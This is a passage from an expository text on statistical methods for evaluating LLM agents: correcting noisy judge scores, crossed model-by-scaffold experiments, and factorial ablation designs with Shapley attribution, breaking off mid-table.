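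*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an agent that is right 50% of the time will appear to be right 45% + 10% = 55% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time will appear to be right 54% + 8% = 62% of the time. The formula recovers both true rates, since (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.5 and (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.6. This judge's raw scores are too high when the true rate is below 67% and too low when it is above.

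Now suppose an update changes only the agent's style. Its answers sound more confident, and the judge accepts more of the wrong ones, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.7. The agent is still right 50% of the time.

| Agent | True rate | Observed rate | Corrected with the old calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Truly better | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| New style only | 50% | 60% | 57% |

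The raw scores show a false gain of 5 points. The old calibration increases it to 7 points because the formula divides by J, which is 0.7 here. With a J of 0.2, the same 5 points would become 25. The evaluator needs labels for the new version's answers to discover the change in specificity. With the new specificity of 0.7, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.3)/0.6, which is 50% again.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a shift in real data. Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and its J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of the biology comparisons, using the same calibration for both models ranked the worse one higher, and the interval for their difference excluded zero. In mathematics, J was closer for the two models, at 0.40 and 0.52.

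Crayton found that a scorer's errors can also depend on the prompt. The scorer with an overall F1 of 0.92 wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of the sound answers, depending on which of six prompts the models had received, though some of this spread may be due to chance because each prompt had only 48 answers. A larger comparison on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence that an apparent effect can depend heavily on the scorer. A follow-up prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt when measured by the scorer, but 2.3 points more when measured by the reference labels, an increase that could have been zero. The reference labels also came from a language model, so the study can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

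### How uncertain is a corrected score?

A corrected score is uncertain because the judge graded a limited number of answers and because people labelled only some of them. Lee and colleagues include both sources in the variance, which is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate over n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ right answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong answers.

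For the original agent in the example, with 500 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected 95% interval extends 9.4 points either way. The usual binomial interval extends only 4.4 points, but it is centred on 55%, the wrong value. Even if the judge graded unlimited answers, the corrected interval would still extend 7.0 points, because the error rates are estimated from only 200 labels. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 400 labels. Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates.

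With intervals this wide, the judge may not be worth using. If people label a random sample of 200 answers and the evaluator averages their labels, the interval extends 6.9 points, about the same as with the judge and unlimited answers. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two chatbots, and found that none beat the human labels alone. A judge did beat the human labels alone on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

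Another correction makes better use of the labels. The evaluator takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on the labelled ones. In the same example, with 200 random labels and unlimited judged answers, the resulting interval extends only 5.3 points. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version called PPI++ gave accurate intervals even with poor judges. The correction needs labels for each model or version scored, so evaluators can't save money by reusing an old calibration.

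The two corrections tolerate different changes. Lee and colleagues' formula still works if the share of right answers changes, because it uses the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers separately. An evaluator can calibrate on a set in which a quarter of the answers are right and then score an agent that is right half the time, whereas the second correction would be biased in that case. But the formula fails if the judge's error rates change, as they did with the new style. If the error rates depend on a known factor, such as answer length, the evaluator can correct short and long answers separately and combine the results. For judges that give scores on a continuous scale, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Translating those scores into expected human ratings requires fewer labels, but the pass-or-fail correction is more robust when evaluators can't control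 what the calibration set contains.

Calibrating the judge separately for each version of an agent protects against a change in style but makes the comparison imprecise. In the example, with 500 judged answers and 200 labels for each version, the interval for the gap between versions is about ±13 points. With 48 labels per prompt, Crayton's correction reduced an apparent effect of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. It is often better to label both versions' answers to the same tasks and compare the labels directly, as Crayton recommends. This is especially important when a judge was also used to choose between agent versions.

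### Which measures need people

A judge that scores several qualities may need a different calibration for each, and some qualities may be unsuitable for calibration. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), who work at the customer-service software company Sprinklr, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three human annotators on 242 telecom and retail conversations. For each measure, they divided one annotator's average score by the judge's. A steady ratio might allow a simple correction if the annotators also agree with one another.

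| Measure | Spread among annotators, as a share of their average | Human score divided by judge's score, telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of details such as order numbers | 11% | 1.68–1.81 |
| Efficient use of turns | 14% | 0.83–0.97 |
| How often users had to repeat or correct themselves | 15% | 0.47–0.56 |
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | 15% | 4.0–6.1 |
| Confirmation whenever safety required it | 20% | 3.1–5.6 |
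| Turns needed to recover from an error | 46% | 1.5–6.1 |
| Success after a speech-recognition error | 77% | 0.12–0.27 |

The first three measures look suitable for calibration, as does a fourth, which records whether the agent asked for clarification when it needed to. The annotators disagreed so much on the last two that a correction fitted to one annotator would not suit another. Singh and colleagues advise clarifying the criteria for recovery before calibrating the judge.

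Their advice on safety is less consistent. They write that the two safety measures suit calibration because people broadly agreed on them, but also that these measures need human validation. The evidence better supports the second recommendation. In the telecom conversations, annotators gave average scores of 0.79 to 1.00 for confirmation before irreversible actions, while the judges averaged about 0.2. Multiplying the judges' scores by five would make the averages similar, but it wouldn't show which conversations were unsafe. The judges were particularly inconsistent when an agent transferred a customer to a person, sometimes treating this as the safe choice and sometimes as a failure.

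The measures that look suitable have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues compared averages over whole sets of conversations, and a judge that gave every conversation the same score could also have a steady ratio. A company would need to check that the judge agrees with the annotators on individual conversations before relying on the correction.

### When human labels are uncertain

Human labels are noisy too, so a judge that disagrees with them may be right. How likely this is depends on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. With agreement this high, noise in the human ratings can't explain much of a judge's disagreement with them.

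Noisy labels distort the correction. Suppose people mislabel 10% of the answers at random in a calibration set where half are right. A judge with a true sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8 will then appear to have a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.73. The corrected gap between the agents at 50% and 60% becomes 0.07/0.56, or 12.5 points instead of 10. If people and the judge make the same mistakes, for example because confident writing misleads both, the judge will instead appear better than it is.

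A judge can agree with people as well as they agree with one another and still differ from them in many cases where they agree, so this comparison, which evaluators sometimes use to defend a judge, is not enough to validate it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa on the hardest label, which had four categories, was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. But on responses where the two people agreed, the judge chose the same category only 45% of the time. With the four categories merged into two, it matched the agreed label 85% of the time, so it could make the broad distinction but not the finer one.

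People may also be worse than a model judge at some tasks. The annotator in Zhuo and Liu's study had to compare each conclusion with a long record of what the agent had read, and the researchers could not tell whether the annotator or the judges had done this better. More labels of the same kind would not show which was better. Evaluators could instead plant errors in otherwise sound work and count how many the judge finds, much as they can test programmed graders with fabricated submissions.

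Experts sometimes disagree because more than one rating is correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that the correct rating can depend on how a rater reads the instructions. For instance, "helpful" may mean that an answer did what the customer asked or that it solved the underlying problem. If the evaluator intends one of these meanings, the instructions should state it, and the experts should relabel the answers.

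If the disagreement remains, the evaluator has to choose a target. One option is to calibrate the judge to the outcome of a fixed procedure for settling disputes, such as a majority vote or a decision by a senior expert. Lee and colleagues suggest that the target could instead be the distribution of human judgments. If three of five experts accept an answer, its label is 0.6, and the correction based on average differences still works. A corrected score of 70% then means that, on average, 70% of such experts would accept the agent's answers. The evaluator has to collect these judgments from people, because a judge's own uncertainty is a poor substitute. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found at best a weak correlation between how uncertain a judge was about an answer and how much people disagreed about it.

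## Experiments that cross models with scaffolds

With a sound grader and enough runs, an evaluator can show that one agent scores higher than another, but the comparison is still confounded if the agents differ in both model and scaffold. Published comparisons often have this problem because companies tend to test their models in their own products.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra solved 35 of them in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and Claude Opus 5 solved 31 in Claude Code. GPT may be the better model, Codex may be the better scaffold, or GPT and Codex may suit each other unusually well. Li and colleagues also ran both models in four other scaffolds, which gave very different answers:

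| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 points |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 points |

### What a crossed design separates

In a *crossed design*, the evaluator runs every model in every scaffold. Each score is the sum of the overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the scaffold, their interaction, and noise.

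For OpenHands and PI alone, the four scores average 49.2%. GPT averages 11.1 points more than Claude, and OpenHands averages 7.9 points more than PI. If these effects added up, Claude would score 49.2 − 5.6 + 4.0 = 47.6% in OpenHands. It actually scored 57.1%. The interaction between model and scaffold, together with noise, accounts for the other 9.5 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) calculates remainders in the same way for ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks.

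Separating the interaction from the noise requires repeated runs, and *MedicalHarness* (2026) includes a separate term for them when it divides up the variation in scores. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, but if tasks vary independently, noise gives a score on 63 tasks a standard deviation of at most about 6 points, the binomial figure. Claude's lead changed by 38 points between OpenHands and PI. Noise in the four scores involved gives that change a standard deviation of at most about 12 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though these are the two most extreme scaffolds. The evidence that the ranking reverses is weaker, because Claude leads by only five tasks in OpenHands and a rerun could easily erase that lead.

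Judging from the logs, such interactions seem to arise from scaffolds' rules for time limits and repeated errors. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the agent until the task's deadline. GPT set its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI and did well there. In one image-editing task, under both PI and openJiuwen, Kimi K3 left out the instruction that closes the program. In PI, the agent waited until the 40-minute deadline and failed. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, and the model found its mistake and passed. OpenHands ends an attempt after repeated identical errors, which hurt Kimi. In 48 of the 55 attempts it ended this way, Kimi had kept sending the same incomplete edit command.

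Some differences in this experiment have causes other than the scaffold's design. Connection errors at the model provider cut short 25 of Kimi's 62 attempts in PI on Terminal-Bench 4, and Li and colleagues counted those attempts as failures. On two of the three benchmarks, they also used a small addition of their own to tell the openJiuwen agents how much time remained.

### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

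*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) gives the fullest report of a crossed experiment. Starace preregistered the predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. The experiment used 139 GAIA questions, which typically require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Of these, 53 were at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2. GAIA's official grader compares the answers with known ones, so the experiment needed no judge.

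The three scaffolds organise the work differently:

- **ReAct** lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools.
- **Planner-actor-rater** has the model write a plan, carry it out, and then review the result and continue if necessary.
- **Planner-executor** has the model write a plan without using tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

Each of the five models attempted every question three times in each scaffold, which makes 6,255 planned attempts. The table gives the Level 2 scores and, for both levels, the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. Attempts that ended in a technical error count as wrong.

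| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Level 2 gap | Level 1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 points | 23 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 points | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 points | 13 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 4 points |

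Starace predicted that at Level 1 the gap between the best and worst scaffolds would be at least 10 points for at least one model, and Haiku's 23-point gap confirmed this. The smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because even three equally good scaffolds will show a gap, just as three runs of one agent do. Starace treats GPT-5.5's 6-point gap as borderline evidence because its interval excludes zero, but the gap can't be negative, so its interval will almost always exclude zero. When Starace compared the scaffolds two at a time, every interval for GPT-5.5 included zero, so the scaffold may have made no difference to that model.

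Two other predictions had little more support. Planner-actor-rater was predicted to beat ReAct only on the harder questions. At Level 2, it clearly beat ReAct with Haiku and Opus, but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. Planner-executor was predicted to help most on questions with attached documents, but only one of ten comparisons supported this, and there were only 16 such questions.

### One scaffold had different tools

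Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools. However, ReAct kept the tools from an existing implementation, which included a web browser but no text editor. The other two scaffolds had a text editor and a web search tool that used the model provider's own search service where available.

Any comparison with ReAct therefore changes the tools as well as the way of working. Starace concludes that planner-actor-rater helps Claude models more than the others, but switching from ReAct to planner-actor-rater also added Anthropic's search service for Claude and Google's for Gemini. The difference between model families could come partly from the search services.

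The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so tool differences don't confound the comparison between them, which still shows a strong interaction between model and scaffold. At Level 2, Haiku scored 20 points lower with planner-executor than with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. Both intervals exclude zero. This is the study's best evidence that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model, because it doesn't rely on ReAct.

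### How lost attempts doubled a gap

During the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its software library did not recognise. The resulting errors ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models and all in the two planning scaffolds. At Level 2, Opus lost 43 of its 258 attempts with planner-actor-rater and none with ReAct.

Opus answered 180 questions correctly with planner-actor-rater and 144 with ReAct. Counting the lost attempts as wrong makes the gap 180/258 − 144/258, or 14 points. Excluding them makes it 180/215 − 144/258, or 28 points, which is the figure in the study's abstract.

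Starace regards the second figure as the corrected one, which assumes that the error affected attempts at random. But the error tended to occur when an agent opened a web page whose address had dropped out of its shortened history. Those attempts were probably longer than average, and so probably on harder questions. If they would have succeeded less often than the rest even without the error, the true gap lies between 14 and 28 points.

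Starace's third analysis also gives 14 points. It uses only the 80 questions that every combination completed at least once, but it still counts lost attempts on those questions as wrong, so it can't settle the matter. None of Opus's first attempts were affected, so comparing only first attempts would have avoided the problem for that model, though the results would have been noisier.

The treatment of lost attempts also affects the prediction that stronger models depend less on the scaffold. These are the gaps for the three Claude models, from weakest to strongest:

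| Questions and treatment of lost attempts | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, counted as wrong | 23 | 7 | 13 |
| Level 1, left out | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Level 2, counted as wrong | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Level 2, left out | 26 | 22 | 28 |

Only the second row shows the steady decline that Starace predicted, so rejecting that prediction seems fair. Starace also concludes that the strongest Claude model gains the most from structured scaffolds on harder questions. That conclusion is less secure because it relies on the last row and on the comparison with ReAct.

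*Harness-Bench* also found no consistent relationship between a model's average score and how much its results varied between scaffolds. Across its ten models, the correlation was −0.73 when a task needed a score of 0.8 to pass, meaning that higher-scoring models varied less, but +0.16 when a task needed full marks. Part of any negative correlation is arithmetic, because a model that passes nearly every task has little room to vary.

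### When answer format looks like a scaffold effect

A scaffold can also change the question the model sees. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are wrong. Each model answered directly or through one of three scaffolds: ReAct, a multi-agent scaffold, and *map-reduce*, which splits a question among several calls to the model and combines the results in a final call. The current version reports 60,112 scored answers, while Starace cites 62,808 from an earlier one.

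| Scaffold | Change in measured safety, compared with direct answers |
|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 points |

Gringras decided in advance to treat average changes within 2 points in either direction as equivalent to no change. The first two scaffolds met that standard, but map-reduce did not, which could suggest that dividing work among several calls makes models less safe.

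Gringras found another explanation in the prompts. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and the map-reduce software usually removed the answer options before passing a question to the first calls. Those calls therefore answered an open-ended question. The final call saw the options and had to match the earlier answers to one of them.

To see how much the format matters, Gringras asked five models the same questions with and without options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on the bias questions and 19.6 points on sycophancy, and lowered the score by 9.2 points on a general knowledge test. The same experiment included a scaffold that sent the whole question to three calls and combined their answers:

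| Format | Direct | Three calls combined |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 of 1,100 | 772 of 1,100 |
| Open question | 843 of 1,100 | 837 of 1,100 |

This scaffold made almost no difference when the format was held constant, while changing the format moved the score by about 6 points. But that doesn't show that format explains the whole 7.3-point loss, because this scaffold never splits the question. The effects also don't fully agree in direction, since removing the options raised the bias and sycophancy scores, whereas map-reduce lowered safety overall. Perhaps the loss occurs when the final call has to match a free answer to options that the earlier calls never saw. The format effect is also confounded with the grading method, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge graded the open ones.

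The averages also hide large interactions between model and scaffold. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. The average of these two changes is a gain of only 1 point, although each score moved by more than 16.

These results are consistent with the large gaps on GAIA. A model can answer a question about bias in a single reply, so a scaffold that leaves the question intact adds little. On GAIA, the model depends on the scaffold to search, open files and recover from errors.

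### A 27-point swing on 15 tasks

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the study that repaired ComtradeBench's grader and scaffold, also reports a small crossed experiment on τ-bench. Three models attempted the same 15 shop tasks once in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
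|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o scored 0.667 with tool calling and 0.400 with ReAct, a difference of four tasks out of 15. It did better with tool calling on six tasks and better with ReAct on two. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time.

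Even that figure is too favourable to the scaffold explanation, because the swing is the largest gap among four scaffolds and three models. The researchers reran Sonnet with tool calling and nothing changed, and it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. Two changed results are what one would expect if the agent had an even chance on four of the tasks and always did the same on the rest. GPT-4o may be less consistent than that. The next table shows how often a swing of at least four tasks would occur if all four scaffolds were equally good and the tasks varied independently:

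| Tasks with an even chance of success | In one given model | In at least one of three models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 15 | 4% | 12% |
| 8 of 15 | 29% | 64% |
| 15 of 15 | 57% | 92% |

The middle row roughly matches GPT-4o's consistency in the original τ-bench tests, so chance alone could quite plausibly have produced the headline swing. Chance could also have produced the changes in ranking, which depend on one or two tasks.

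There is more evidence that ReAct is generally weak. It came last for all three models and solved 21 of 45 tasks across them, while tool calling solved 31. If the scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last for all three models only about 6% of the time, ignoring ties. The researchers treat the figures as estimates, not as a test, which seems right.

### Does a new scaffold change more than a rerun?

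Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also reran every model in at least one scaffold, a control that most of these experiments lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed the result on 13%, and changing the model changed it on 26%.

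With only 45 tasks, even a 13-point difference would go undetected about half the time, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on another 445 tasks. Averaged over these models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), even though Claude Code is a full commercial product and mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool and a very short prompt.

Reruns also revealed a false positive. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.024). With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

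A few combinations did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the larger set. One possible reason is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at this limit, and 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

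Liu and Han found much smaller differences between scaffolds than Li and colleagues, who saw differences of up to 27 points for the same model. Noise explains some of this gap, because Li and colleagues had fewer tasks and no repeated runs. The tasks also differ. Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours per task, so a hung command or an early stop may be more likely to ruin an attempt. Both teams trace some of their largest effects to specific settings, such as time limits and reply lengths, that hurt one model but not another. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work, also found that neither scaffold consistently helped or hurt.

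### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

Since few evaluators can afford to cross everything, they disagree about which scaffold to use when comparing models. The Terminal-Bench 4 results show how much this choice can matter:

| Scaffold used | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands for both | 57.1% | 49.2% | Which model does better in OpenHands? |
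| Each maker's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | Which company's product does better? |
| The best of five for each | 57.1% | 60.3% | Which model can reach the higher score with these scaffolds? |
| The average of the four shared ones | 40.9% | 54.0% | Which model does better in a typical scaffold? |

Supporters of a common scaffold argue that it removes an obvious difference between the agents, costs little and is easy for others to reproduce. Liu and Han's results support using one for software repair, where a minimal scaffold did about as well as an elaborate one for most of the models they tested.

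The main objection is that a common scaffold may still suit one model better. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) demonstrates this for multiple-choice tests without agents. When 12 models took the same tests in 26 reasonable ways, four different models came first in at least one of them. Training can create a similar advantage. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A result from one common scaffold therefore supports a claim about models only in that scaffold. Averaging over several scaffolds helps, but a small number still leaves much uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT's average lead across four scaffolds is 13 points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +38 if the four are treated as a sample of the scaffolds people might use.

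One reason to test each model with its best scaffold is that buyers will choose a combination that works. Safety evaluators also want to know the most a model can do, and a poor scaffold would make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. Such a comparison supports claims about what each model can achieve with the scaffolds and effort available.

Someone has to find and configure the best available scaffold for each model, and the model maker's own scaffold is not a safe substitute. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, but Codex was not the best for GPT on any of them. Configuration can matter even more than the choice of scaffold. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

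Comparisons by a scaffold's own developers need particular care for this reason. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compares its scaffold for small models with three others, using four open models and 18 tasks. Its scaffold averaged 0.886 out of 1, while the others averaged between 0.405 and 0.631. Such a large gap is plausible, because the paper describes the other scaffolds as designed for large models, and many of the failed attempts stopped almost at once. But the developers knew their own scaffold best, and independent users might get higher scores with the others.

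Picking the best scaffold favours lucky scores, just as picking the best of several agent variants does. GPT led Claude by only two tasks when each used its best of five scaffolds, and both models' scores are probably too high. When *Harness-Bench* compares using one scaffold for all models with choosing one for each model, it guards against this by choosing scaffolds on one set of results and scoring them on another.

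An evaluator without the budget to test every model with every scaffold can follow Starace's suggestion and run one alternative to the common scaffold, preferably with a rerun of the original for comparison. If the gap between two models changes more between scaffolds than between reruns, the evaluator should report the gap for each scaffold instead of a single ranking.

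## Experiments that change the parts of one agent

A crossed experiment can show that a scaffold suits one model better than another, but not which part of the scaffold is responsible. To find that out, an engineer keeps the model fixed and switches the scaffold's components on and off. Suppose a coding agent has two optional components: a memory that stores notes from earlier tasks, and a planner that writes a plan before the work starts. The four possible versions score as follows:

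| | No planner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40% | 43% |
| Memory | 44% | 41% |

Adding memory alone raises the agent's score from 40% to 44%, and adding the planner alone raises it to 43%. If these gains added up, the agent with both would score 47%. It scores 41%, so the interaction is 41 − 44 − 43 + 40 = −6 points. This could happen if, for example, the notes and the plan often conflicted. A team that added both components in one upgrade would see the score rise only from 40% to 41% and might conclude that neither matters much.

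Changing one component at a time can mislead too. An engineer who adds memory to the bare agent gains 4 points and concludes that memory helps. Another engineer ablates memory, removing it from the full agent, and the score rises from 41% to 43%, so memory seems to do harm. Both measurements are correct, but each applies only to the version of the agent that the engineer started from. The planner's effect also reverses, from +3 points on the bare agent to −3 on the full agent. If the second engineer removes both components because the score rose when each was ablated separately, the score drops from 41% to 40%.

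### Noise in an interaction

Suppose that each of the four scores comes from one run and has a standard deviation of s. The variances of independent runs add, which gives:

- **Difference between two versions:** √2 × s.
- **Main effect:** s. This is a component's average effect with and without the other component. For memory it is [(44 − 40) + (41 − 43)]/2 = +1. It combines four scores and divides by two.
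- **Interaction:** 2s. It combines the same four scores without dividing. Some textbooks define the interaction as half this amount, which also halves its standard deviation.

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median noise floor of s = 1.5, which gives the interaction a standard deviation of 3 points. The interaction of −6 is the largest effect in the example, but it is only two standard deviations from zero, just past the usual threshold for significance. By the usual power formula, one run of each version has about a 50% chance of detecting a true interaction of this size, and two runs of each have about an 80% chance. An interaction of −3 would take eight runs of each version to detect with the same 80% chance.

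### Dividing the credit

Many papers add components in a fixed order and credit each one with the improvement at its step. *RPMS* (2026) describes an agent that plans household tasks in a simulated home. Rules alone raised its success rate by 14.9 points, and rules and memory together raised it by 23.9. In that order, memory gets credit for 9.0 points, but it might get more or less if it were added first. The researchers therefore designed the experiment to test all four combinations of the two, keeping the model, instructions and settings the same.

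The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders. The invented agent has two:

| Order | Memory's contribution | Planner's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Memory first | +4 | −3 |
| Planner first | −2 | +3 |
| Average | +1 | 0 |

The shares always add up to the total gain, here +1. This is useful for dividing credit or costs among the teams that built the components.

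The shares are much less useful to an engineer deciding what to ship. The planner raises the score by 3 points without memory and lowers it by 3 with memory, but its share is 0, which suggests that it makes no difference. The shares also don't show that the best version has memory and no planner. Computing exact shares requires a score for every combination, and an engineer with those scores can pick the combination with the highest score.

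*AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Shapley values inside an agent that manages a simulated share portfolio and learns from results which parts of its scaffold to rely on. The agent's average Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 1.04 over five runs with a credit formula that included Shapley attribution, and 2.13 when every part got equal credit. Xu and colleagues think the elaborate formula mostly amplified noise. Shapley attribution was only one of the formula's three ingredients, so the result is weak evidence against Shapley attribution.

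### All eight combinations of three tools

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the components. Two components need four versions, three need eight and ten need 1,024. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, used this design with an agent built on GPT-5.2. It translated 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The agent only had to state each theorem, not prove it. The three tools were:

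- **feedback**, which compiles the agent's code and returns any error messages;
- **search**, which looks up names and definitions in Lean's mathematical library or on the web;
- **draft**, which asks a smaller model with special training in Lean for a first version.

A translation counted as a success if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both accepted its meaning.

| Other tools | Without feedback | With feedback |
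|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Draft | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Draft and search | 36.00% | 60.50% |

The main effects were +32.3 points for feedback, +6.8 for search and +0.9 for the draft. Search added 12.4 points without feedback but only 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1. A likely reason is that both tools rely on the same installed library, so the compiler's error messages already include much of what the agent would look up. The draft added 3.9 points without feedback but lowered the score by 2.0 with it, an interaction of −5.9.

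The 95% intervals for the main effects extend a little over 3 points either way. The intervals for interactions are about twice as wide, so the interaction of −11.1 is clearly different from zero, while the one of −5.9 is borderline.

The version with no tools was a single reply from the model rather than an agent run, so adding the first tool also let the model work in several steps. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues argue that an agent without tools amounts to a single reply, but such an agent could still have revised its work. The four versions with the draft tool all ran as agents, so the interaction between feedback and search among them (−9.75) doesn't depend on the version with no tools.

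With all eight scores, it is possible to compare three ways of crediting the tools:

| Tool | Gain when added to no tools | Loss when removed from all three | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 41.50 | 24.50 | 32.54 |
| Search | 13.25 | 1.75 | 7.04 |
| Draft | 4.75 | −1.50 | 1.17 |
| Sum | 59.50 | 24.75 | 40.75 |

The three tools together added 40.75 points. Summing the gains from adding each tool separately to the bare model overstates that total by almost half, and summing the losses from removing each tool separately from the full agent understates it by more than a third. All three columns rank the tools in the same order, so any of them is enough to identify which tool mattered most.

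### Running only some of the combinations

A *fractional factorial design* saves money by running a balanced selection of the combinations. For three tools, one standard selection has four versions: each tool alone, and all three together. The estimated effect of the draft is then the average of the two versions with it minus the average of the two without it:

(24.50 + 60.50)/2 − (61.25 + 33.00)/2 = −4.6

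The full design gave +0.9. The estimate from the four selected versions is wrong because, in those versions, the agent has the draft exactly when it has both feedback and search or neither. This mixes the effect of the draft with the interaction between feedback and search, and no analysis of these four scores can separate them. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*. The other four versions have the opposite bias and would give an estimate of +6.5.

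The estimated effect of feedback is +32.1 in the first selection, almost the same as in the full design, because the interaction aliased with it is close to zero. A fractional design is therefore good for finding one or two large effects among components that interact little. It is also safer with more components. For example, with five components, an evaluator can choose 16 of the 32 versions so that main effects and interactions between pairs are aliased only with interactions among three or more components, which are often small.

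### Two components that get in each other's way

*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) tested two kinds of memory in an agent that answers questions by querying a database. The agent made five attempts at each question. After an attempt, a language model could extract facts about the database, write a reflection on what had gone wrong, or do both, and later attempts received these notes. The table shows pass@5, although attempts that shared notes were not independent.

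| Memory | WikiSQL, 51 questions | WikiTQ, 49 questions |
|---|---|---|
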